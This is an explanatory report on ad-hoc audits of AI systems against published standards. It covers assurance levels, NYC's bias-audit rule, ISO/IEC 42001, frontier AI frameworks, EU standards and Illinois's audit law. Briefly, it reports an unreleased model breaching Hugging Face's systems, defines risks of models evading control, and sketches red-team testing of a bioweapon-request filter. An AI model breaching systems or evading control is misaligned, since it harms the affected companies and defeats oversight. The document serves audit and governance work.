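# Ad-hoc audits of AI systems against published standards

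## What an ad-hoc audit is

In an audit of an AI system, an auditor compares the system, or the company behind it, with criteria published beforehand to determine how far it meets them. An audit is ad hoc when a particular occasion prompts it, such as a product launch, a purchase, an accident or a regulator's demand. It ends with a report whose conclusion holds for a stated date or version of the system.

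Accountants and safety inspectors have done audits for well over a century, but AI auditing is little more than a decade old, and people in the field use the word "audit" loosely. In *Auditing of AI*, a review of the field, Mökander (2023) warns that without a shared understanding of the term, outsiders will struggle to verify a claim that a system has passed an audit. For example, a hospital manager who reads "independently audited" in a sales brochure needs to ask who audited the system and against what standard.

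### Three parties and four elements

Suppose a hospital wants to buy a model that reads chest X-rays and flags probable pneumonia. Before signing, it asks the vendor for a report from an outside auditing firm. The firm is the auditor, the vendor is the auditee, and the hospital is the third party that relies on the report.

*ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (Malaysian Institute of Accountants, 2022), the international standard for assurance work outside financial statements, calls the same three parties the practitioner, the responsible party and the intended users. Under that standard, the work is meant to raise the confidence of users other than the responsible party. A report that reassures only the vendor's own managers may be useful to them, but it does not serve that purpose.

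The audit itself has four elements:

- The subject is version 4.2 of the model, as the vendor ships it.
- The criteria come from a published standard which requires, say, that such a model catch at least 90% of pneumonias in every adult age group.
- The evidence is what the firm gathers. It runs the model on 2,000 X-rays with known diagnoses and reads the vendor's test records.
- The conclusion is the firm's overall judgement. The model caught 94% of cases in patients under 65 and 86% in older patients, so version 4.2 did not meet the standard on the day of the test.

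The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) distinguishes two steps within that last element in its *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026). A finding is the result of comparing a piece of evidence with a criterion. The conclusion is the auditor's overall judgement, based on all the findings and the aims of the audit. The X-ray audit produced one finding of conformity and one of nonconformity. ISO wrote this guidance for audits of management systems, meaning an organisation's policies and processes, but allows its use for other audits if the auditors have the specific competence the subject requires.

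Besides standards, ISO lists laws, regulations and an organisation's own policies as possible audit criteria, so an auditor can hold a vendor to its own promises. The pass mark must exist before the test. In *Assessing AI*, a report for the Center for Democracy & Technology, a US advocacy group, Bogen (2025) asks evaluators to set the range of acceptable results in advance. Otherwise, a vendor that already knows the figure is 86%, as in the example, can usually find an argument for a threshold of 85%.

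### Neighbouring activities

Bogen complains that people use "audit", "evaluation", "impact assessment", "red-teaming" and "assurance" interchangeably. The same test run can serve several of these activities, but people use them to answer different questions.

An evaluation of the X-ray model would only report the two percentages and leave the reader to decide whether 86% is good enough. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines evaluation as any activity that measures, characterises or analyses the properties of AI systems or of the organisations that run them. It uses "verification" for confirming that one specific claim is true, and "assessment" as the umbrella term for evaluation and verification. An audit normally includes evaluations and also judges the results against a criterion. Much of what AI companies publish about new models is evaluation in this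 sense, even when the testing is rigorous.

An impact assessment examines whom a system could harm, and how. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute, summarising a report on the terminology, distinguishes two types by timing. A risk assessment looks at potential harms before launch, and an impact evaluation looks at effects on people afterwards. Neither needs a threshold for passing. However, checking whether the vendor carried out an impact assessment required by law would be an audit.

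Red-teaming is adversarial testing in which people try to make the system produce harmful outputs or expose its weaknesses. Bogen points out that the term covers two aims. Some red teams look for harms that nobody foresaw, which calls for a varied group of testers with few restrictions. Others test whether a particular safeguard holds, which calls for specialists and often a fixed protocol. Safeguard tests can supply evidence for an audit quite directly, while open-ended searches are better at revealing gaps in the audit's criteria.

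Certification and accreditation come after the examination. Both are forms of attestation. *Attestation*, an entry in the glossary of the European data-infrastructure project Gaia-X, uses ISO's definition of the term as issuing a statement, based on a decision, that someone has demonstrated fulfilment of specified requirements. When a company issues such a statement about itself, it is called a declaration. *What is certification?* (2021), from the International Accreditation Forum, the umbrella body for accreditors until 2026, defines certification as "third-party attestation related to products, processes, systems or persons".

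Gaia-X's *Accreditation*, again following ISO, describes accreditation as a statement about the competence, impartiality and consistency of the body that does the checking. In the hospital's case, an auditor examines the model, a certifier may issue a certificate based on that examination, and an accreditor vouches for the certifier. The hospital can have an audit without certification or accreditation, and an audit that ends in a list of failures is still a complete audit. A certificate also does not settle liability, since ISO states in a note to the definition that attestation does not by itself provide contractual or other legal guarantees.

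### First, second and third parties

Audits also differ by the auditor's relationship to the organisation being audited. Under ISO's guidance, a first-party audit is one that an organisation conducts on itself or has someone conduct on its behalf. A second-party audit is conducted by someone with an interest in the organisation, typically a customer, or by someone acting for them. A third-party audit is conducted by an independent auditing organisation or a government agency, so this category includes regulators' inspections. For the X-ray model, the first-, second- and third-party auditors would be the vendor's quality team, the hospital's own engineers and the outside firm.

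If the hospital hires the outside firm purely as its agent, ISO's wording makes the audit second-party, although nobody from the hospital takes part. If the vendor pays the firm, the words "on its behalf" could make the audit first-party, yet certification bodies commonly take fees from the companies they certify, and their audits are still called third-party. Below, a third-party auditor is one who belongs to neither the auditee nor its customer, regardless of who pays for or controls the audit. Bogen reserves her highest grade of independence for investigators who face no constraint on what they examine or how they describe it, and an outside firm under contract may or may not have that freedom.

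### Limited and reasonable assurance

Two auditors can apply the same criteria to the same model and deserve different amounts of trust, because one examined it more thoroughly. The accountants' standard addresses this with engagement risk, which is the risk that the auditor reaches an inappropriate conclusion when the information under examination is materially wrong, meaning wrong by enough to influence a user's decision. Engagement risk includes only the error of passing something that should fail, so wrongly failing a sound model doesn't count toward it.

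In a reasonable assurance engagement, the auditor gathers enough evidence to reduce engagement risk to an acceptably low level. In a limited assurance engagement, the auditor does less work and accepts a higher risk. According to ICAEW, the institute of chartered accountants in England and Wales, a reasonable assurance report states that "in our opinion" the information is reasonably stated, while a limited assurance report states that "nothing came to our attention" to indicate a material misstatement.

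The difference between limited and reasonable assurance is large, but a hurried reader will miss it. An auditor who hardly looks can truthfully report that nothing came to their attention. The international standard therefore requires even limited work to raise users' confidence by an amount "clearly more than inconsequential". That minimum is low, so the confidence limited assurance provides can still vary widely. ICAEW recommends that the report describe the work well enough for readers to judge it. The size of error that counts as material is the same at both levels. For frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, Brundage and colleagues have expanded the two levels into a scale of four AI Assurance Levels.

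The standard also distinguishes attestation engagements from direct engagements, a distinction that applies well to AI. In an attestation engagement, someone else, usually the auditee, has done the measuring, and the auditor checks the result. In a direct engagement, the auditor does the measuring. If the X-ray vendor publishes its own accuracy figures and the firm examines how the vendor got them, that is an attestation engagement. If the firm runs the 2,000 images itself, the engagement is direct. An attestation engagement costs less, but the vendor chooses what to measure unless the criteria specify it.

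### Two senses of "ad hoc"

ISO's defined auditing terms do not include "ad hoc", and writing on AI often uses it as a criticism. NTIA's *AI System Evaluations* (2024) quotes with approval the US National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee's observation that organisations create their practices for trustworthy AI "in a relatively ad hoc way", meaning that each improvises. An ad-hoc audit against a published standard may be unplanned, but it is not improvised in that sense, because its criteria already existed.

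In the strict sense, an ad-hoc audit is one that somebody calls for on a particular occasion. The nearest established term is "event-triggered reviews", which Brundage and colleagues define as audits that follow major training runs, model releases, significant incidents or notable new integrations. The hospital's purchase would be a smaller event of the same type.

In the wider sense, an ad-hoc audit is any audit whose conclusion holds for a stated date or version, including separate audits that recur every year. "Point-in-time audit" is a better name for this sense. The calendar triggers a yearly audit, so it is not strictly ad hoc, but its report also goes out of date between audits. Below, "ad-hoc audit" has only the strict sense, which matters for who can call for an audit and when. "Point-in-time audit" is used for the contrast with continuous certification, in which repeated checks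 keep a certificate valid.

Some researchers prefer not to use the word "audit" for most of this work. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) associates it with "episodic inspections triggered by external scrutiny or failure" and instead uses "assurance" for an ongoing and possibly voluntary process of improvement. The criticism of episodic inspection is serious, but "assurance" is a less fortunate choice of word, because accountants use it to mean the confidence that an engagement provides, and a one-off audit can provide a good deal of that.

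### From company accounts to frontier AI

Mökander traces the word "audit" to the Latin for a hearing, since Roman officials examined accounts that people gave aloud. He dates modern auditing from Britain's Joint Stock Companies Act of 1844, which required directors to give investors audited financial statements. Shareholders of large companies could not watch the managers themselves, so they needed someone who could. Safety auditing developed in the same century, after workers in British industry organised and demanded protection from accidents. Safety auditors check whether a business follows its own policies and meets its legal duties, and audits of AI developers now take much the same form.

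Algorithm audits also derive from field experiments that expose discrimination, which social scientists have called "audit studies" since the 1950s. In Mökander's example, Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004) sent employers fictitious résumés that differed only in the name, and those with white-sounding names were 50% more likely to get a callback. Researchers applied the method to software after Sandvig and colleagues published *Auditing Algorithms* in 2014. The best-known case is Buolamwini and Gebru's *Gender Shades* (2018), which showed that commercial systems for classifying faces by gender were far more accurate for lighter-skinned men than for darker-skinned women. The AI Now Institute, a policy research group, treats such work as a separate category because the investigators had no contract with the companies they examined.

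Professional auditors work with the auditee's cooperation and, in a phrase Mökander takes from the sociologist Michael Power, produce comfort. Audit studies, by contrast, tend to be adversarial and are often meant to provoke a reaction. They also seldom use a published standard. *Gender Shades* measured a disparity and left the conclusion to readers, so it is an evaluation under the definitions above, though that hardly makes it less valuable.

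AI auditing inherited both habits, with uneven results. In *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, Davis, Martin and Moon (2026) screened 4,259 documents for AI audits that look beyond the model to the system around it, and found 58. Nearly two-thirds of those proposed an audit method without applying an existing one. The review uses aerospace certification as its benchmark, because it has outside auditors, a traceable process that follows a standard, and tests at the level where faults occur. It concludes that AI systems largely lack these protections. Its database searches date from November 2024, so it misses most of the literature on frontier developers.

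That newest branch took shape in January 2026, when Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, launched the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI). Fortune (2026) reported that the nonprofit advocates outside audits so that AI companies do not evaluate their own work. Brundage writes in *The Launch of AVERI* that the institute does not aim to become the industry's auditor, though it plans pilot audits.

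The paper by Brundage and colleagues from the same month gives the definition that the field now has to use or argue against. Under this definition, outside auditors rigorously check what frontier developers claim about safety and security, and judge the companies' systems and practices by the relevant standards. Both tasks depend on "deep, secure access to non-public information". "Frontier" covers general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the state of the art.

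Each part of the definition narrows or widens the ordinary idea of an audit:

- Verifying claims means that a company's own statements can serve as criteria even where no outside standard exists.
- Because auditors examine "practices" as well as systems, the subject is the whole company, including models that it uses only internally.
- The demand for non-public information rules out work like *Gender Shades*, which relied on what any customer could see.

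One version of the paper's definition also includes "ongoing" evaluation, so frontier AI auditing is broader than ad-hoc auditing, and event-triggered review is one part of it. The paper is a proposal, and several of its authors work for organisations that already test AI models or could expect to do the auditing. The paper acknowledges that the scheme does not work without meaningful standards to audit against and strong incentives to comply with them.

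Policy has since moved faster than the standards. In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord centred on independent audits and internal controls, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. On 3 December, the signatories, with SpaceX now listed in place of xAI, agreed to "hire an external auditor to monitor model safety" by the end of the year, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post.

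The word "monitor" suggests something more continuous than an ad-hoc audit, but *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing, and the pledges are voluntary. Oddly, the companies have until 31 January 2027 to put minimum internal standards for their controls in place, a month after the auditors are due to start work.

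## The published standards that audits measure against

Some published criteria used to audit AI systems specify a number to check, while others use a word such as "appropriate" or "acceptable" that the auditor has to interpret before comparing the system with the criterion. The wording of a criterion can affect the result as much as the thoroughness of the testing.

### What makes a criterion auditable

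ISAE 3000, the accountants' standard for assurance work, lists five qualities of a suitable criterion: relevance, completeness, reliability, neutrality and understandability. Reliability here means that different auditors in similar circumstances would measure the thing in much the same way, so "measurable" is a plainer word for it. The X-ray standard in the hospital example, under which a model must catch at least 90% of pneumonias in every adult age group, has some of these qualities and lacks others:

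- It is relevant, because the hospital's decision depends on how many pneumonias the model misses.
- It is not complete. It sets no limit on false alarms, so a model that flagged every X-ray would catch 100% of pneumonias and pass.
- It is only partly measurable, because it does not define "age group". One auditor might split patients at 65, while another uses ten-year bands and finds a failure among the over-85s.
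- It is neutral only if its drafters had no stake in the result, which rules out the vendor.
- It is understandable if the hospital manager and the auditor read it the same way. A manager could take it to mean that 90% of the model's alarms are correct, which is a different measure.

More evidence usually helps auditors settle disagreements about what they measured, but it won't settle what a vague standard requires. If one firm measures 86% and another 91% on the same model, testing it on a larger set of X-rays should bring their results closer. But if the standard requires only "adequate" accuracy in older patients, both firms could measure 86% and still disagree about whether the model passes, because one compares it with radiologists who catch 85% and the other with the 94% that the model achieves in younger patients. Faveri, Auld and Renckens (2024), in *AI Audit Objects, Credentialing,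 and the Race-to-the-Bottom*, ask whether a system should pass at 50%, 80% or 81%, and point out that countless tests for bias exist without agreement on which test suits which system.

### A metric fixed by law

New York City's Local Law 144 of 2021 gives auditors less discretion than most AI standards do. An employer or employment agency may not use an automated tool that substantially assists or replaces human judgement in hiring or promotion unless an independent auditor has examined the tool for bias within the past year. The employer or agency must also publish a summary of the results and notify candidates. The New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) sets out the calculation for the bias audit.

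A group's selection rate is the share of its applicants whom the tool moves forward. Its impact ratio is that rate divided by the rate of the most selected group. Suppose 100 men and 80 women apply, and the tool selects 40 men and 24 women:

- selection rate for men = 40 / 100 = 0.40
- selection rate for women = 24 / 80 = 0.30
- impact ratio for women = 0.30 / 0.40 = 0.75

The men's ratio is 1.00 because men have the highest selection rate. The employer publishes both figures and may keep using the tool, since the rule sets no pass mark. The rule cites federal guidelines for its arithmetic. Those guidelines treated a ratio below four-fifths, such as 0.75, as evidence of adverse impact, but the city did not adopt that threshold. Under the definitions used here, the "bias audit" is therefore an evaluation. An employer passes or fails on whether it obtained and published one, and many employers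 apparently did not.

A ratio of 0.75 does not prove discrimination either. With so few applicants, a gap of at least ten percentage points would occur by chance about one time in six even if the tool treated men and women alike. If the tool had selected two more women, the ratio would have been 0.81. A high ratio also does not show that a tool works well, since one that picked applicants at random would score close to 1.00 in a large sample.

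The calculation covers sex, race and ethnicity, and combinations of them, but not age or disability. For tools that score candidates, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the whole sample's median. An employer that interviews only the top tenth of scorers could therefore publish a reassuring ratio even if very few women reach an interview. An employer that has never used the tool may also rely on other employers' data, and the published ratio then describes only those employers' applicants.

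Two auditors can follow even this rule and publish different results, because they are allowed to leave out of the ratios any category that makes up less than 2% of the data. One of the Department's worked tables covers 2,571 applicants, of whom 17 were Native American or Alaska Native women. The tool selected seven of them, which gives a ratio of 0.789, the lowest in the table and below four-fifths. An auditor who excluded that group would report a lowest ratio of 0.806, for Black men, which is above four-fifths. The auditor must justify the exclusion and publish the group's numbers, so a reader could still work out the missing ratio.

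### Management-system standards

ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, is the international standard for AI management systems, meaning the policies, responsibilities and routines with which an organisation develops or uses AI. The organisation has to adopt an AI policy, assess risks and effects on people, decide how to treat the risks, check its own performance and correct what goes wrong. An annex lists 38 controls, and the organisation has to justify applying or omitting each one. The auditor reads the documents, interviews staff and samples records to see whether practice matches the documents.

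ISO/IEC 42001 does not test how a model behaves. An auditor applying it to the X-ray vendor would ask whether the vendor had considered the risk of missing pneumonia in older patients, who decided what to do about it, and whether anyone followed up. A vendor that measured 86%, judged that tolerable and documented its reasons could well conform, even though the same model would fail a standard that requires 90%.

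There are still good reasons to examine processes. Faveri and colleagues explain that a common performance standard can be impractical because AI systems differ so much between industries and uses, whereas most organisations can follow a common management standard. Manheim, Martin and colleagues (2024) add in *The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards* that inspecting the finished product can miss faults. For instance, tampering with training data may leave no visible trace in the final model, so an auditor has to look at how the developer collected and checked the data. They compare this with medicines and nuclear power, where regulators oversee the design process because nobody can establish safety from the end result alone.

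An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate applies to the company, but a buyer may mistake it for proof that the model passed a test. ISO/IEC 42006, the standard for the certifiers, also applies to organisations rather than models.

### Voluntary frameworks and private schemes

The AI Risk Management Framework, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) issued in 2023, is looser still. It groups desirable outcomes under four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. One outcome under "measure" is that an organisation evaluates fairness and bias and documents the results. At least on a literal reading, a company that did this would achieve the outcome even if the results were very poor.

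NIST wrote its framework as voluntary guidance for organisations of every kind and deliberately left each one to decide how much risk to tolerate. An auditor can use the framework as a list of subjects to cover, but needs targets from elsewhere, usually from the company, to give a pass or fail. In 2023 the US president ordered NIST to develop guidance and benchmarks for auditing dangerous AI capabilities. Manheim and colleagues note that this mandate came without funding, and the next president revoked the order in January 2025.

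AIUC-1 is a private standard for AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with some independence. It comes from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a startup that also arranges insurance for such agents. Its requirements cover data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and society. Unlike ISO/IEC 42001, it includes technical tests of the agent itself, repeated every quarter.

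Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, welcomes a joint offering from AIUC and the AICPA, the professional body of American accountants. It pairs AIUC-1 certification with SOC 2, an established examination of a service company's controls over security and similar matters. Avani Desai has a commercial interest, since she runs an assessment firm that sells AI assurance, but the pairing makes sense because SOC 2 covers the company's controls and AIUC-1 covers what the agent does when someone attacks it.

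As an insurance business, AIUC has reason to want tests that predict losses, which favours strictness, but it also promotes a certificate and has reason to want customers to obtain it. Which incentive prevails will depend on who controls revisions of the criteria, and in a private scheme the owner does.

### Standards that the auditee wrote

Frontier developers publish frontier AI frameworks, which explain how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, describes such frameworks as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act. An auditor who checks a developer against its framework is using a standard that the developer wrote.

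A single sentence shows how much work an auditor has to do. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), in a version the company has since replaced, opens by restating its commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without "safety and security measures that will keep risks below acceptable levels". The policy later sets more detailed standards, but suppose an auditor had only this sentence. The numbers and the safeguard in the example below are invented.

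1. The auditor first settles which models the sentence covers. Say that "capable of causing catastrophic harm" includes any model that gives a novice substantial help in making a biological weapon. Someone has to judge what counts as substantial.
2. Next comes a requirement: before release, the developer must have a filter running on every public version of the model to block requests for such help. The sentence does not mention filters. Choosing this measure means leaving others aside, such as protecting the model from theft.
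3. For evidence, the auditor obtains the settings in force on release day, to confirm that the filter was on, and has specialists submit 1,000 prohibited requests. The test is only as hard as the specialists are skilled and persistent.
4. The pass condition is that no more than five of the 1,000 requests get a useful answer. Someone has to grade "useful", and nothing in the sentence produces the number five.

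Even a perfect score would not prove that the developer had kept its promise. If none of the 1,000 requests succeeds, and they are a random sample of what attackers would try, the auditor can be 95% confident that the true success rate is below about 0.3%. Real attackers adapt, so that figure is optimistic. Whether 0.3% keeps the risk "below acceptable levels" depends on how many people try, how often they retry and how much they could have done without the model. It also depends on what level the developer considers acceptable, which the auditor cannot measure.

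An easier reading would have the auditor ask only whether the responsible people at the company followed their own procedure and concluded that the risk was acceptable. Signed minutes would be enough to show this, but the company could then pass just by signing them. Two honest auditors could choose different readings and reach opposite conclusions about the same model without either making a mistake.

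Similar interpretive work is under way on the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) examines a single commitment in that code, on who at a developer is responsible for managing systemic risk. It interprets the text by its ordinary meaning, the surrounding law and its purpose, and ends with a detailed checklist for allocating four responsibilities: oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. An auditor could use the checklist fairly directly. The same commitment also obliges developers to promote a "healthy risk culture", which will be harder to check.

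Procedural promises are much easier to turn into audit checks. In April 2026 Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees separate from its management, the power to approve the company's choice of external reviewers for its risk reports. The requirement is the Trust's approval, the evidence is a dated record of that approval, and the company passes if the date is before the review. An audit of a frontier framework is therefore likely to be strongest on procedure and weakest on the level of risk, which is what most readers care about.

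Standards that companies write for themselves can be vague, and companies can also change them when they start to bind. Fortune (2025) reported that in April 2025 OpenAI said it would consider releasing a model that posed "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one. It had previously said that it would release nothing above "medium risk". In August 2026 OpenAI was rewriting the same document, its Preparedness Framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company had determined that its upcoming system Astra might have reached a critical threshold for cybersecurity. Another unreleased model had breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to GovAI, Anthropic's first policy committed it to pausing development and deployment if adequate safeguards were not ready before a model reached the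 next capability level. Anthropic substantially revised its policy in February 2026.

Manheim and colleagues find the arrangement unacceptable and compare it to a business setting the standards for its own financial audit. In its favor, developers know most about their models, the models change quickly, and a rewrite after an accident may well make the rules stricter. Holding a company to its own standards also catches broken promises. NTIA, the US agency that advises the president on telecommunications policy, says an audit should at least be able to validate claims about performance, limitations and governance controls.

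Audits against self-written frameworks reward vagueness unless someone else sets a minimum for what a framework must contain, because a developer that promises only "appropriate" measures can hardly fail, while one that promises a specific test with a specific threshold can. An auditor can at least state which version was in force and list what changed since the previous one. OpenAI's newer *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to explain how the company's practices fit California's law and the EU code, has a section on how OpenAI updates, approves and assesses the document. An auditor can check whether OpenAI follows this procedure, although OpenAI wrote the procedure too.

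### The European harmonised standards

The European Union is working on harmonised standards for the AI systems that its AI Act classes as high-risk, such as those used in hiring, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. European standards bodies write these technical standards at the European Commission's request to fill in the detail of the law. If the Commission's review finds that a standard accurately reflects the law, the Commission publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. Authorities then presume that a system conforming to the standard meets the corresponding legal requirements.

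As of October 2026 there was one such standard for the AI Act. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated that month, traces the delay. The Commission requested standards in May 2023, before the Act was final, and set a deadline of April 2025. The two standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, missed it, and the Commission issued a new request in June 2025. The new deadline was August 2025 according to the timeline and August 2026 according to a presentation published by the Council of the EU, but the bodies missed it in either case.

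In October 2025, CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) announced a small drafting group and a faster approval process. If a draft did well in the public enquiry, the bodies would skip the formal vote and leave comments from the enquiry for the next version. They called the measure exceptional and temporary. This saves time, but the first edition of a standard may then contain faults that reviewers have already pointed out.

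Europe's first harmonised AI standard is EN 18286, which covers quality management systems. CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026, and it took legal effect on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology regulation. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) links it to Article 17 of the Act, which requires providers of high-risk systems to have a quality management system. Like ISO/IEC 42001, it is about organisations. Companies that already use the ISO standard can start from a mapping between that standard and the Act's obligations, according to *BS EN 18286:2026* (2026) from BSI, the British standards body, but the ISO certificate alone does not bring the legal presumption.

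The standards that would let an auditor examine a system's behaviour are still drafts. Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a Luxembourg government data sheet from July, lists separate drafts on risk management, logging, transparency, human oversight, cybersecurity, bias, dataset quality and conformity assessment. The European Parliament timeline listed the remaining standards as still under development in October. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the high-risk rules to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others, partly because standards were missing.

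By October 2026, the Commission had not even requested standards for general-purpose models. It points developers to the code of practice instead, but following the code does not give them the presumption of conformity.

Private bodies are writing these standards, and an NGO complained that the Commission had not done enough to keep the process transparent and inclusive. The European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), a decision of 25 November, found no maladministration. The Ombudsman accepted that the Commission reviews the standards meaningfully before approving them, but urged it to press the standards bodies to be more open.

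### Whether audits should wait for standards

Some people want to delay audits, or at least the creation of institutions around them, because so few criteria are settled. In July 2025 a California Senate committee heard arguments on AB 1405, a bill that would require auditors who assess AI systems under state law to enrol with a state agency and meet basic ethical and transparency rules. Citizen Portal's *Committee advances bill to register third-party AI auditors after split testimony* (2025), a machine-written summary of the hearing, reports that the California Chamber of Commerce called the bill "premature". The Chamber's representative argued that the field lacked objective standards and a professional framework for judging auditors, so a registry would encourage audits of questionable quality and "breed distrust".

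In response, the head of the Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group that supported the bill, said that business depends on audited financial statements and that registered auditors could give the public similar confidence in AI. The sponsor added that the bill made auditors accountable without requiring anyone to undergo an audit. The committee advanced the bill by 11 votes to 2, after its author accepted an amendment that would make auditors document their claims about how well their methods work.

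The Chamber speaks for businesses that would be audited, so it has an interest in delay, but others share its worry. Respondents to NTIA's request for public comments disagreed about whether independent audits were possible before criteria were agreed, and the agency saw a problem in governments proposing mandatory audits without clear guidance. NTIA cites the term "audit-washing", which Ellen Goodman and Julia Trehu coined for the use of weak criteria to misrepresent a system's characteristics or risks. It still recommended requiring audits for designated high-risk systems, drawing on recognised standards where they exist.

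Waiting also has drawbacks that the Chamber's argument does not address. Europe postponed its rules while it waited for standards, and companies went on selling the systems. Auditors will discover which criteria fail in practice only by carrying out audits. The weakness of the accounting analogy is that financial auditors do have agreed standards, which independent boards maintain.

Manheim and colleagues want such boards for AI. They go further than the Chamber by arguing that writing fixed audit standards now is both insufficient and harmful. Standards multiply and contradict one another, and nobody is responsible for retiring old ones. The joint ISO and IEC committee on AI alone had 44 published standards and 48 in development by July 2026, according to Portail Qualité.

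Fixed standards also become outdated quickly. The paper's example is ChatGPT, which within a year moved to a new underlying model and then gained the ability to handle images. In early 2023, a program called AutoGPT chained copies of a language model together to pursue multi-step plans, a use no earlier audit had tested for. A model can even become more dangerous without changing, if better biological design tools appear and it can help people use them.

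Two further objections concern publication. If a standard sets a numerical limit on risk or bias, and compliance costs money, developers have a reason to go right up to the limit. Public test questions can also end up in a model's training data, so the model may be tested on questions it was trained on. Publishing the criterion and the method while keeping the questions secret partly solves the second problem, though the model may still learn from similar questions.

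The proposed boards would develop audit methods and keep revising them. Developers would take part alongside regulators and people whom AI systems might harm, but would not be in control. The paper draws on examples such as accounting standards boards, the International Atomic Energy Agency and the US Food and Drug Administration. It also separates audits from requirements. An auditor could establish whether a model can assist with a certain kind of abuse, and leave lawmakers to decide whether a company may sell such a model.

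Separating measurement from limits partly eases the dispute about timing, because people can agree on how to measure something long before they agree on how much of it to allow. Local Law 144 defines an impact ratio but sets no minimum, so an employer with a ratio of 0.33 complies as fully as one with 0.99. Audits of this kind are useful only if someone with the power to act on the results reads them.

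The case against fixed standards is also stronger for some standards than for others. Capability tests for the newest models go out of date within months, but a selection rate means the same thing whatever software produced it, and a rule that someone must approve a release in writing goes out of date slowly. A board would be most valuable for capability tests, where it would have to work much faster than CEN and CENELEC and be more independent than the developers who now revise their own frameworks. The paper acknowledges that industries have captured regulators and standards in other fields, and a board that relied on frontier developers for its technical knowledge would face the same risk.

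## The laws, contracts and pledges that call for audits

Most outside audits of AI systems happen because a buyer or insurer demands one by contract, a law requires one at set intervals, a regulator orders one in response to a concern, or a company has pledged to have one. Audits demanded by contract or ordered by a regulator are usually ad hoc in the strict sense, because a purchase, a claim or an incident prompts them. Audits that a law requires every year are also point-in-time audits, but they are not ad hoc in this sense. Whether a pledged audit is ad hoc depends on the pledge's wording, and the wording of the White House accord, the most prominent pledge so far, does not settle this.

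### Contracts with buyers and insurers

The hospital in the X-ray example can get an audit even if no law requires one. It can refuse to sign the contract until the vendor supplies an audit report, and it can have the contract require further audits every year, for each major version, or after a serious missed diagnosis.

A large customer can also choose the standard. A small clinic will more often have to accept a report that the vendor commissioned earlier and shows to everyone. That report may describe a version the vendor no longer ships. Desai, who runs an assessment firm, says an executive comparing vendors needs to find out who did the work, whether they had the right expertise, which safeguards they examined and what they left out. She warns that customers may mistake a favourable report with a narrow scope for an endorsement of the whole system. A buyer can avoid much of this by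 settling the scope in the contract before the audit starts.

An insurer has more reason than most buyers to read an audit report closely, because it pays when the system fails. It might ask for an audit before selling a policy or after a claim. AIUC, a startup that arranges insurance for AI agents, instead built quarterly tests into its own standard, which is closer to continuous certification than to an ad-hoc audit.

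Contracts bind only the parties that sign them. An AI vendor and a hospital can agree to keep an audit report confidential, and the patients whose X-rays the model reads will usually have no right to see it.

### Illinois's yearly audit

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires the largest AI developers to hire an outside auditor every year from 2028 and to publish a redacted version of the auditor's report.

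The duty applies to any "large frontier developer", meaning a company that has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations, including later fine-tuning. The company and its affiliates must also have had combined gross revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year. A startup that trained such a model but had less revenue would have to publish some basic information about the model, but would not need an audit.

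The duty begins on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a developer first qualifies, whichever is later. A developer whose revenue first passed $500 million during 2028 would qualify at the start of 2029, so its duty would begin around 1 April. The Act requires the developer to "annually retain" an auditor but sets no deadline for the auditor to finish.

The auditor examines compliance with Section 10 of the Act, which mainly requires the developer to write, publish and follow a frontier AI framework covering ten subjects. These include the thresholds at which a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, the developer's safeguards, the protection of unreleased models from theft, and the risks from the developer's internal use of its models. The Act defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious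 injuries, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime that a model commits without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading control.

Illinois sets no limit on how much of this risk a developer may run. The developer must describe its approach to each subject and then do what it described, so the standard for the audit is the developer's own framework. A developer that materially modifies its framework must publish the new version, with a justification, within 30 days. It also may not make materially false or misleading statements about whether it follows the framework.

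The audit also covers two other duties in Section 10. At each launch, the developer must publish a summary of its catastrophic-risk assessments and of the extent to which outside evaluators took part. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it sets, the developer must also send the state a summary of any assessment of the risks from internal use.

The auditor is entitled to "all materials reasonably necessary" for the work, including unredacted versions of everything the developer has published under the Act. The developer may impose security rules, such as making the auditor read documents on its premises or restricting notes and copies. The Act does not expressly mention tests on the model, so an auditor who wanted to run some would have to argue that the model counts as necessary material.

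The auditor's report must contain:

- a description of whether the developer has "substantially complied" with Section 10;
- any material deviations, with an explanation of each and any recommendations for improvement;
- a detailed assessment of the developer's internal controls, including whether it has put senior staff in charge and given them real authority;
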